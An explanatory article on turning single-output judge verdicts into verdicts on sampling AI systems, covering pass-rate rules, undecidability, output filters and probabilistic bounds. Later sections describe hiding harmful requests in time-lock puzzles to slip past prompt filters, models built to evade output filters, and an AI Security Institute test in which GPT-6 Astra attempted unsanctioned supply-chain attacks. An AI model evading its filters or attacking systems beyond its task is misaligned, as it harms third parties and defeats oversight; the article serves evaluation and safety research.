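# From verdicts on single sampled outputs to verdicts on a stochastic AI system

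## A judge of single outputs and a system that samples them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given an input, usually called a prompt, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Because of the random draws, the same model can give an acceptable answer to a prompt on one run and a wrong or harmful answer on the next.

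Researchers and developers test such systems largely by checking outputs one at a time. A test suite runs a piece of generated code, a classifier scores a reply for toxicity, or a second language model grades an answer. But a decision to release a system, or to trust it with a task, concerns the whole system, including outputs it has not yet produced. Evaluators therefore need a rule for getting from verdicts on single outputs to a verdict on the system, and they use several. Some evaluators require every possible output to pass. Others look at how often outputs pass, how the system does on its worst prompt, or how many failures will occur in real use. These rules can give different verdicts on the same system even when they rely on the same judge of single outputs.

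### The judge function

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) define the single-output verdict precisely in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a paper on computability, the study of what programs can and cannot decide. They write an AI model as M(i) = o, where the program M takes an input i and returns an output o, both strings of bytes. A second program, the judge function J(i, o), reads both strings and returns True if the output is acceptable for that input according to some set of values, and False otherwise.

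Melo and colleagues require the judge J to be non-trivial, meaning that it rejects at least one input-output pair and, for every input, accepts at least one output. The second condition ensures that a perfect system is at least conceivable. They also assume that someone has already done the hard work of writing a J that captures what people want. Under these assumptions, they argue that no program can decide, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept all of its outputs.

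In this notation each input has one output, so a verdict on the output is also a verdict on how the model handles that input. This is no longer true when the model samples its outputs, because the same input can produce different outputs. Melo and colleagues touch on this problem when discussing agents, programs that call a language model in a loop and act on its replies. They write that such a loop carries no implicit guarantee of satisfying a judge "only defined in terms of one sample of the LLM". They are mainly worried there about loops that never end and so never give the judge a finished output, but the remark also applies to loops that end. For example, an agent that makes 50 independent calls, each with a 0.59% chance of a rejected output, will produce at least one rejected output in about 26% of its runs.

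One solution is to broaden what counts as an output. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats an agent's whole attempt at a task as a single output, including its actions, the states it observes and its exchanges with the user, and grades the attempt once as a success or a failure. This accounts for the agent's interaction loop but not for randomness, because a second attempt at the same task can follow a different path to a different result.

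The other repair is to include the randomness in the notation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the score of a model A on a question x as A(x, ε), where ε is the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Similarly, one can write M(i, ε) = o. The definition of Melo and colleagues then still applies for any one seed, but this leaves open what to conclude about all the other seeds.

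### How a language model samples

The pieces of text are tokens, words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step the model assigns every token v in the vocabulary a score z(v), its logit, which can be any real number. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T), with the sum running over all tokens u.

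T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Setting T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

Choosing a token then takes two operations, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) separates more carefully than most accounts do. The first reshapes the probabilities by temperature, truncation or both. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The second operation draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. This is like dividing a line of length 1 into one piece per remaining token, each as long as that token's probability,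 and choosing the token whose piece contains a random point on the line.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If so, the equation M(i) = o holds again under greedy decoding.

We can show what the settings do with a vocabulary of three tokens, X, Y and Z, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0.

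| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the judge rejects every answer beginning with Z and accepts all others, the last column is the chance of failure on this prompt. It ranges from zero to almost one in five, even though the model's scores stay the same. Any failure rate therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings.

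As Aboulalaâ points out, temperature alone never reduces a token's probability to zero, however low the setting, whereas truncation does. If implausible tokens keep a combined probability of 3% at each step, a figure Aboulalaâ uses for illustration, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists another way to exclude tokens, grammar-constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that keep the output valid under a specified syntax, such as a data format.

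### Acceptance probability and the prompt distribution

For a fixed prompt i and fixed settings, the acceptance probability a(i) is the probability that the judge returns True for a sampled output. Written out, it is a sum over all complete outputs:

a(i) = Σ P(o given i) × J(i, o), counting True as 1 and False as 0.

The failure probability for prompt i is f(i) = 1 − a(i). So the judge's binary verdicts on outputs give each prompt a number between 0 and 1, and a single sampled output is judged a failure with that probability.

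Several groups have defined the same quantity in different ways. Milletarì and Kundu call it the success probability of a task. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define it in terms of failure, calling the chance that a query produces some unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They found many queries with small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, under 0.01 for instance, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model refused on most runs. So a refusal on one run does not show that a(i) equals 1.

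When a model's token probabilities are available, the sum can in principle be computed without sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a deterministic judge that reads only the finished response. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so the paper's program explores the most probable branches first and reports lower and upper bounds on a(i). The gap between the bounds comes from the branches it has not yet explored.

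A system receives many prompts, so a verdict on it depends on which prompts count and how much. The prompt distribution D specifies this by giving each prompt a probability. Each test or use of the system then involves two draws, first a prompt from D and then an output from the model. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the first draw with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent succeeds in 35% of attempts. If the two tasks are equally common, the same agent with the same judge succeeds in 50%.

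The two draws are also separate sources of variation in test results. Wang splits the total variance of a score into data variance, which arises because prompts differ in difficulty, and prediction variance, which arises because the same prompt gives different outputs. Averaging over many runs of each prompt reduces prediction variance but not data variance, since the extra runs add no new prompts.

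### Six rules and two systems

Two hypothetical systems show how much the verdict depends on the rule. System A receives 100 equally likely prompts. It never fails on 90 of them, fails with probability 0.01 on each of another 9, and fails with probability 0.5 on the remaining one. System B fails with probability 0.0059 on every prompt. The table applies six rules to both systems, where E is the average over the prompt distribution.

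| Rule | Formula | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | J(i, o) = True for every prompt i and every output o the system can produce | False | False | Neither |
| Average pass rate | E[a(i)] | 99.41% | 99.41% | Neither |
| All of k attempts, k = 10 | E[a(i)^k] | 98.1% | 94.3% | A |
| Worst prompt | lowest a(i) over the stated prompts | 50% | 99.41% | B |
| Share of prompts above a failure threshold t | probability under D that f(i) > t | 10% at t = 0.001; 1% at t = 0.1 | 100% at t = 0.001; 0% at t = 0.1 | A at t = 0.001; B at t = 0.1 |
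| At least one failure in n uses, n = 1,000 | 1 − (1 − E[f(i)])^n | 99.7% | 99.7% | Neither |

Melo and colleagues ask their hypothetical verifier to apply the universal rule. This rule ignores probability, so a system that failed once in a trillion runs on a single prompt would get the same False as A and B. The rule is even stricter when systems sample by temperature alone, because every string of tokens up to the length limit then has some chance of appearing. If the judge rejects any of those strings as an answer to a permitted prompt, every model sampled this way gets False.

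The third rule, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in settings such as customer service, where users need the same task to go right every time. It measures the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Raising each prompt's acceptance probability to the tenth power and then averaging gives A its 98.1%, whereas averaging first would give 94.3%, the same as B. B's failures are spread evenly, and because the power function is convex, an even spread gives the lowest possible score on this rule for a system with an average pass rate of 99.41%. It gives the highest possible score on the worst-prompt rule, since the lowest value in a set can never exceed the average. The clustering of A's failures therefore helps A on pass^k and hurts it on the worst-prompt rule.

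Which of these matters more depends on the use. If the prompt on which A's failures cluster is a request for help with a poison, a 50% failure rate on it is serious even with no failures on the other prompts. If it is an obscure spreadsheet question, most users of A will never ask it, and they will get steadier service than they would from B.

Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking of A and B under the same rule. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky when its acceptance probability falls below a threshold, set at 90% in their experiments. At 90%, one in a hundred of A's prompts is risky and none of B's are. At 99.9%, all of B's prompts are risky, compared with ten of A's. The rule also ignores how far below the threshold a prompt falls, so at 90%, a prompt that fails 11% of the time counts as much as one that always fails.

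For the last row, Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk of n given queries as 1 minus the product of their acceptance probabilities. If each use draws a fresh, independent prompt from D, the chance of at least one failure depends only on the average failure probability, so A and B tie. They no longer tie if someone picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times. The chance of seeing a failure is then 99.7% with B but only about 10% with A, because 90 of A's prompts never fail. Anyone making a claim about "n uses" therefore needs to state whether those uses repeat the same prompt.

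For the same reason, some tests cannot distinguish A from B, however long they run. If a tester draws a new prompt for each output and records only True or False, both systems produce a string of independent results with a 0.59% failure rate. In Wang's decomposition, the total variance of a single result is the same for A and B, but all of B's comes from the sampling of outputs, while about 42% of A's comes from which prompt was drawn. To detect this difference, a tester has to run the same prompts repeatedly and keep each prompt's results separate. The tester can use confidence intervals to work out how many runs are needed.

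Most of the rules in the table yield a number, so a pass or fail verdict also requires a threshold. With a threshold of 95% acceptance, both systems pass on the average rate. Only A passes when all ten attempts must be accepted, and only B passes on the worst prompt.

The ranking of real systems can reverse in the same way. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports eight attempts by each of two models on 25 tasks. The Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and the Opus model on 17. Opus succeeded in all eight attempts on six tasks, and Gemini on none. The first count corresponds to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where an automatic test can pick out a successful attempt. A bank's customer usually has no such test and gets only one attempt. With 25 tasks, the gap of two in the first count is slight.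 The second count can be read as a forecast for eight new attempts only if, as *Bank-World* notes, attempts are independent and the configuration is fixed.

The choice of rule also affects whether a change to a system looks like an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on about 500 tasks from five business settings, before and after further training. The average pass rate rose in all five settings, by 3.9 percentage points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts barely changed, but the estimated chance of repeated success rose. They interpret this to mean that the training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

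## The view that no possible output may fail

The case for the universal rule starts from failures that nobody would accept at any stated frequency, even though the rule looks too blunt to be useful because it returned False for both System A and System B. A hospital buying a dosing assistant, for example, wants to know that it never recommends a lethal dose. Learning that 99.41%, or even 99.9999%, of its recommendations are survivable would not establish that.

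A failure rate also holds only for the prompt distribution it was measured on, so it no longer applies if new users bring different questions or an attacker chooses the prompts. The universal verdict does not depend on a distribution, so it holds for any user. It also holds for any number of uses, whereas a system that fails on average once in a million independent uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next million.

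Engineers have long made claims of this form. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) describe a safety property, as computer scientists use the term, as the requirement that "nothing bad happens" at any point while a system runs. A typical example is the requirement that a vehicle never hit an obstacle. They also note that aviation standards often state safety as a rate, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours. Aviation uses both kinds of claim, since researchers have worked on formal proofs for collision-avoidance systems, while regulators set an acceptable fatality rate for the aircraft.

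### Properties of one run and properties of many

Computer scientists use the concept of a trace property to separate the universal rule from rules about rates. A trace is one run of the system, here a prompt i and the output o it received. A trace property is a condition that one can check on each trace separately, and a system has the property when all its possible traces meet the condition. The universal verdict has this form. If S is the set of all pairs (i, o) that the system can produce, and G is the set of all pairs that the judge accepts, then the verdict is True exactly when S is contained in G.

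A pass rate does not have this form, because "at least 99% of outputs pass" is neither true nor false of a single output. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives mean response time and percentage uptime as examples of hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of a system's executions. The paper proposes a logic for hyperproperties that involve probabilities, such as the requirement that two starting states lead to some result with equal probability. The requirement that two wordings of the same question have the same acceptance probability is of this type.

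One rejected output permanently refutes a universal verdict but cannot refute a claimed pass rate of 99%. Removing possible outputs can never turn a universal verdict from True to False, because if all the outputs are good, the remaining ones are too. It can lower a pass rate, though, if the removed outputs were good. Someone who wants a universal verdict can therefore restrict a system's outputs without putting that verdict at risk, and most attempts to rescue the rule do this.

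### Why no program can check every model

Melo and colleagues prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system "will always satisfice" the judge. They apply Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

The proof shows that a verifier for AI models would also solve the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

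1. Suppose that a verifier V exists. Given the code of any model and of the judge, V always stops. It returns True if the model gives an accepted output on every input, and False otherwise.
2. Take any program P and any input x, and ask whether P stops on x.
3. Build a model M′ that responds to every prompt i by first running P on x. If that run ends, M′ discards the result and returns an output that the judge accepts for i. At least one such output exists by assumption, and M′ can find it by trying one string after another.
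4. If P stops on x, M′ gives an accepted output to every prompt, and V returns True. If P never stops, M′ never answers. The proof counts this as a failure, so V returns False.
5. V's answer therefore reveals whether P stops on x. Since this works for every P and x, V would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So V cannot exist.

Someone who regards a model that never returns an output as harmless can change the third step so that M′ returns a rejected output after P stops. V then returns False exactly when P stops, which leads to the same contradiction.

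Because of the word "arbitrary", the argument rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. It leaves open whether someone can check a particular model, as Melo and colleagues stress. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, so if its input has L bits, a tester can run all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to every answer. If the model samples, the tester must also go through every possible output for each input, but a length limit keeps the number of outputs finite.

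A finite set of inputs can still be far too large to check exhaustively. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token takes 16 bits, so prompts of only five tokens reach that limit. Exhaustive checking can work for a small controller with a few thousand possible inputs, but not for a chatbot. The size of the search is the obstacle for real language models, and they would be no easier to check if Rice's theorem were false.

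In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that finite, halting designs are less of a solution than Melo and colleagues suggest. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can decide the question for one fixed finite system, but uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to argue that no algorithm can provide a guarantee covering all finite systems at once. This matters for a system that rewrites its own code, because every new version needs a new check. A developer who releases one fixed set of weights makes no claim about all finite systems, so the objection has little force until the developer updates the weights.

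### Why sampling makes the verdict False

A simpler objection needs no theory of computability. Softmax builds its probabilities from exponentials, which are always positive, so no temperature above zero rules out any token. The probability of a whole string o, made up of the tokens v₁ to vₙ, is the product

P(o given i) = P(v₁ given i) × P(v₂ given i, v₁) × … × P(vₙ given i, v₁, …, vₙ₋₁).

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are all positive, so it is positive too. The marker that ends an answer is also a token, so the model can stop after any string. Every string within the length limit is therefore a possible output for every prompt, and one rejected string makes the universal verdict False. In practice, computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, which rules out some strings, but developers don't choose which ones.

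This derivation applies however good the model is. A carefully trained model and a careless one both get False, so the verdict depends only on the judge. More training does not change the verdict either. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, using a rule that forbids the token "bad". A developer could collect many outputs, delete those containing "bad" and fine-tune the model on the rest. The new model would write "bad" less often, but fine-tuning never makes a token's probability exactly zero. Neither does reinforcement learning or training on human preferences, so every string that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

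Supporters of the universal rule can reply that nobody meant to count such remote possibilities. If each token of a forbidden 20-token answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, and no one will ever see it. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the rule into one that tolerates some rate of failure, because it requires a probability cutoff below which an output no longer counts as possible.

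Truncation avoids the problem without such a concession, because top-k and top-p give excluded tokens a probability of exactly zero. The verdict then depends on the model again, but it can still be False, because truncation selects tokens by probability, regardless of safety. With k = 40, a harmful answer remains possible if each of its tokens is among the 40 most probable at its step. Each prompt can have up to 40¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁰, possible 100-token answers, too many to judge one by one.

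Masking is a more direct method that sets the probability of a banned token to zero at each step and rescales the others, so the ban holds with certainty. Kim and colleagues point out that this distorts the model's remaining output. Suppose that answers begin with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and that the model continues A with "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10% of the time, but always continues B with "good". If we discard every answer containing "bad", those beginning with A make up 9% of the remainder (0.05 out of 0.55). If we mask "bad" instead, A still begins half of all answers, and all of these continue with "good", which rarely follows A without masking.

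Masking also works only for rules that can be stated token by token. Even if the token "bad" is masked, the model can still write the word as "b" followed by "ad", and no list of tokens separates dangerous chemistry advice from harmless advice.

### Building the guarantee in

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should design systems to satisfy the judge from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary models afterwards. One of their designs puts the judge inside the system. When the model produces an output o for a prompt i, the system computes J(i, o). If the result is True, the user receives o. Otherwise, the user receives a fallback output that the judge is known to accept for that prompt.

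This works for any model that always halts, and the combined system passes the universal rule by construction. The model can still sample every string, but only accepted strings reach the user, so the positive-probability argument applies to the model but no longer to the system. For an agent, the filter must check each command before it takes effect. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the agent's loop after a set number of steps, so that the judge always has an output to examine.

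The fallback can be hard to supply. A polite refusal may work for every prompt if the judge only checks for harm, but if the judge accepts only the correct answer to a mathematics problem, finding a fallback means solving the problem. Melo and colleagues assume that an acceptable output exists for every input, but a running system must also have that output available. The filter is therefore better suited to enforcing prohibitions than to ensuring correctness.

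A system that always returned the refusal would also pass the universal rule, so passing it is no evidence of usefulness. Rejection sampling preserves more of the model's abilities. Kim and colleagues use its simplest form, drawing outputs until the judge accepts one and returning it. When the draws come from the original model, an accepted output o reaches the user with probability P(o given i) / a(i), where a(i) is the acceptance probability. Accepted outputs therefore keep their relative frequencies, unlike under masking.

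The method is slow when a(i) is small, because it needs 1 / a(i) draws on average. Kim and colleagues tested it on rules that models seldom satisfy by chance. In one test, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to write 30-token texts containing the string "amazing", and only 0.23% of its texts (about one in 435) contained it. The researchers then trained a second model to propose candidates that were more likely to pass while staying close to the first model's accepted outputs. This raised acceptance to 41.6%, or about 2.4 draws per accepted text. In another test, GPT-2 had to give stories with sad openings a happy ending, as scored by a sentiment classifier, and acceptance rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

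Drawing from a second model brings back some distortion, and the paper includes a theorem about how much. Write g for the ideal distribution, that of the original model's accepted outputs, a′ for the proposal model, and g′ for what users receive after filtering. Then

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Neither term on the right can exceed the left-hand side, so bringing the proposal closer to the ideal limits both the distortion and the number of draws. Simply prompting Gemma to use the word "amazing" also raised acceptance, but the texts became less varied and the word clustered near the beginning.

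Drawing until something passes can take a very long time on a hard prompt, and it never ends if a(i) is zero. A practical system would cap the number of tries and then use the fallback. Suppose the acceptance probability is 0.9 and the system allows three independent tries. All three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the user gets the fallback once in 1,000 requests, and the system needs 1.11 tries on average. On a prompt with an acceptance probability of 0.1, the same system uses the fallback 73% of the time. In both cases every delivered output is accepted, so the universal verdict is True. The fallback rate still matters because it measures how often the system fails to be useful.

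Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge accepts some harmful outputs, the filter delivers them, and each extra try gives the model another chance to produce one. Melo and colleagues regard Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that block potentially harmful text, as a practical version of their design. But these filters learn from examples, so there is no proof that they recognise everything they should block.

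### When the judge is too expensive to run

The filter also requires enough computing resources to run the judge on every output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines filters that lack these resources. Its main proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic messages that can be created quickly but opened only by a long computation. Cryptographers have proposed concrete constructions, whose security rests on unproven assumptions.

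To attack a filter that reads only the prompt, someone locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve it, and so cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing prompts for which this attack succeeds. They defend the assumption of a faster filter by noting that a filter as powerful as the model could be used in the model's place. When the model and the attacker share a secret key, the attack also defeats slower filters, and the proof needs a weaker cryptographic assumption.

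Their theorem about output filters is more relevant here, because Melo and colleagues' filter reads outputs. It shows that for every model M, there is a model M′ of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of M, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The theorem assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm directly.

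This is consistent with Melo and colleagues, who assume a judge that the system can run. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A filter for leaked email addresses can compare each output with a list. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The harm may only appear once somebody carries out the plan.

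Their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make AI safe goes further than their theorems, which show only that some models defeat every efficient filter. They concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but reply that flaws that once looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work on every model, but it gives a developer little information about how well a filter works on a particular model.

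### Proofs about the whole output distribution

Proving an upper limit on the probability of failure is a middle course between testing a few samples and proving that no output can fail. Wadhwa and colleagues' program BEAVER and the method in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) both do this by following the model's token probabilities through many possible outputs. Both of these recent methods need access to those probabilities, and so far they have handled only short outputs.

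| | BEAVER | Markov-chain method |
|---|---|---|
| Judges it can use | Any deterministic test of the finished response, such as a text match, a code analyser, a classifier or a language model run deterministically | Any program that gives a finished sequence a pass or a fail; the tests used a rule on the order of manufacturing steps and a chemistry program |
| Models in the tests | Five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters | A 4-layer GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and an 87-million-parameter GPT-2 with about 2,700 |
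| Longest output | 16 tokens for privacy, 32 for code and toxicity | 20 tokens |
| Average time per prompt | About two minutes for code and toxicity | Under a second for the small model, about nine minutes for the larger |

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers for one prompt. Its lower and upper bounds on the acceptance probability start at 0 and 1. It then repeatedly picks the most probable unsettled branch. If the answer on that branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens and adds a branch for each. If the answer is finished, BEAVER applies the judge. The lower bound is the total probability of the answers accepted so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those rejected.

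Suppose the first run of the model gives three opening tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. BEAVER expands the most probable one and finds a finished answer with a total probability of 0.5, leaving the other 0.1 of that branch unsettled. The judge accepts the answer, so the bounds are now 0.5 and 1. Next, the branch with probability 0.3 yields a finished answer with a total probability of 0.25, which the judge rejects, so the upper bound falls to 0.75. A quarter of the probability is still unsettled, but BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky because the upper bound is below the 90% threshold.

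Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always taking the most probable branch needs the fewest model runs to settle everything above a chosen probability. To keep the computation tractable, the program also drops very improbable tokens, but it counts their probability as possibly accepted so that the upper bound remains valid.

The experiments covered three tasks with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combined an ordinary test request with an adversarial system prompt, a hidden instruction meant to bring out bad behaviour. In the privacy task, the judge rejected any response containing one of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron archive. From the 300 prompts for this task, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution are risky, meaning that the model reveals a listed address with a probability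 above 10%. Each prompt also shows the model five names with their addresses from the same email domain, so the model may have produced some of the listed addresses by guessing the pattern rather than from memory.

The bounds for each prompt are proven, but the 42% is an estimate from a random sample of prompts. For insecure code, the corresponding figure was at least 27% for every model. For toxicity, it ranged from at least 14% for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, to between 83% and 90% for three of the others.

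Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with a program that samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses. On the toxicity task with Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER ran the model less often but certified 281 of the 300 prompts as risky, compared with 52 for the sampling program. This comparison somewhat overstates BEAVER's advantage, because a tester who is satisfied with statistical confidence could use a few dozen samples to flag a prompt that fails half the time. BEAVER's bound, however, holds with certainty for that judge and length limit at temperature 1.

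Even that bound is often inconclusive. With Llama-3.3-70B, 120 of the 300 code prompts were certified neither as risky nor as safe. "Safe" here means only that the acceptance probability is at least 90%, which is far weaker than saying that no possible output fails.

Spieker and colleagues use model checking, an established technique for proving properties of hardware and software. They represent generation as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next. Each state is a partial output, and each move adds a token with the probability the model gives it. To keep the chain small, they create separate states only for tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%. The remaining probability goes to a collecting state called LOW_PROB, as does any path whose total probability drops below 0.0001. Paths that reach the length limit go to another collecting state.

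They then query the chain in PCTL, a formal language for statements about probabilities over time. A typical query is for the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "success". PRISM, an existing model checker, computes this exactly for the chain. The true probability for the model is at least this value, and at most this value plus the probability in the collecting states.

Spieker and colleagues mainly tested a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part from six features, such as its geometry and surface finish. Other researchers had trained versions of it on different shares of the data, and those trained on 15% or more got every test part right under greedy decoding. When Spieker and colleagues examined the full distribution at temperature 1, the average proven probability of a valid plan was 90.7% for the model trained on 15% of the data and 97.4% for the one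 trained on 70%. The remaining 9.3% and 2.6% are the probability in the collecting states, much of which may belong to other valid plans, so they are not known failure rates. The perfect test scores did not show that the models spread their probability this widely.

The larger model, which writes chemical formulas, did much worse. Of the 200 prompts, 90 led to at least one chemically valid molecule. For those 90, about two thirds of the probability of finished outputs was on invalid ones.

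The planning model also shows how close such a method can come to the universal verdict. Only 7,840 different parts are possible, so under greedy decoding a developer could settle the verdict by running the model once on each part. For sampled plans, Spieker and colleagues checked whether the model ever put manufacturing steps in the wrong order, for example grinding a part before giving it its basic shape. For every model trained on at least 10% of the data, the probability of this in the chain was exactly zero on all test parts. But that zero covers only the paths the program kept, and they warn that it does not certify the absence of violations. For the model trained on 70% of the data, wrongly ordered plans could still account for up to 2.6% of the probability on average.

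## The view that pass rates decide

When nobody can prove that a system never fails, its operator can still ask how many failures to expect. The average pass rate answers this question. Over n uses with prompts from a distribution D, the expected number of failures is

n × E[f(i)],

where f(i) is the failure probability on prompt i and E is the average over D. Suppose a program that drafts invoices has an average failure probability of 0.59% and handles 100,000 requests a month. The company using it should expect 590 faulty invoices. If a clerk needs four minutes to correct each one, that comes to about 39 hours of work.

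The formula holds for any spread of failures over prompts, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. System A, whose failures cluster on a few prompts, would therefore take up the same 39 hours of the company's time as System B, which fails equally often on all of them. The formula also holds when the uses are not independent. Sending one randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times still gives an expected 5.9 failures with either system, although A will usually produce none and occasionally about 500.

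The argument for judging systems by their average pass rate assumes that every failure does the same damage and that no failure makes another better or worse. The expected total harm then depends only on the average failure rate, so any other rule can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one system fails 2% of the time on every prompt, and another fails half the time on one prompt in a hundred but never on the rest. A rule that compares systems on their worst prompts favours the first, although that system fails four times as often overall.

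Much everyday work, such as transcribing recordings or sorting support tickets, roughly fits the assumption. A wrong label on one ticket does not make a wrong label on another any worse. The assumption fails for leaking a password, because the first leak causes nearly all the damage. It also fails for two safety systems that back each other up, because harm occurs only when both fail at once.

The argument still holds when failures differ in severity, as long as their harms add up. If h(i) is the harm from a failure on prompt i, the expected total harm is n × E[f(i) × h(i)]. Suppose 95% of a coding assistant's requests concern formatting. It fails on 2% of these, and each failure wastes one minute. The other 5% are database changes, where it fails 0.1% of the time and each failure wastes 1,000 minutes. The average pass rate is 98.1%, and only about one failure in 380 involves the database.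 Database failures account for 72% of the lost time, however, so an evaluator would need the average weighted by harm rather than the plain pass rate.

An average pass rate also doesn't show who bears the failures. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training, the average rose in all five business settings. But across the 507 tasks, the observed pass rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are probably noise, since an approximate 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only 164 of the 417 tasks whose rate changed. If some of the falls are real, the company gains from the new model while customers with those tasks lose. That trade is harder to defend when those customers had no say in it than when one party bears all the failures.

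### What a pass rate describes

A pass rate describes the combination of a model, its settings, a prompt distribution and a judge. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, illustrates how much each matters.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests attacked real systems outside the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release to find out whether it would do the same. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They put the model into simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated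 everything the agent interacted with, so no attack was real. The most severe failure was an attempt to deliver malicious code to an open-source software project outside the exercise, which is a form of supply-chain attack.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went this far in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for a full set of 500 runs. GPT-5.5, which is older than both models, went this far in none of its runs, but it faced only a subset of the scenarios.

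| Part of the claim | AISI's choice | What it means for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity | The rate covers what the model attempts. The filters would probably have stopped much of it |
| Settings | Maximum reasoning effort, at most 200 turns per run | Some runs ended while the model was stuck on an early step, so a longer limit could raise the rate |
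| Prompt distribution | Scenarios written with guidance on what tends to bring out the behaviour | The rate in ordinary use could be much lower |
| Judge | Language models with detailed grading instructions, which researchers validated by human review | Counting earlier steps, such as creating a fake identity, as failures could only raise the rate |

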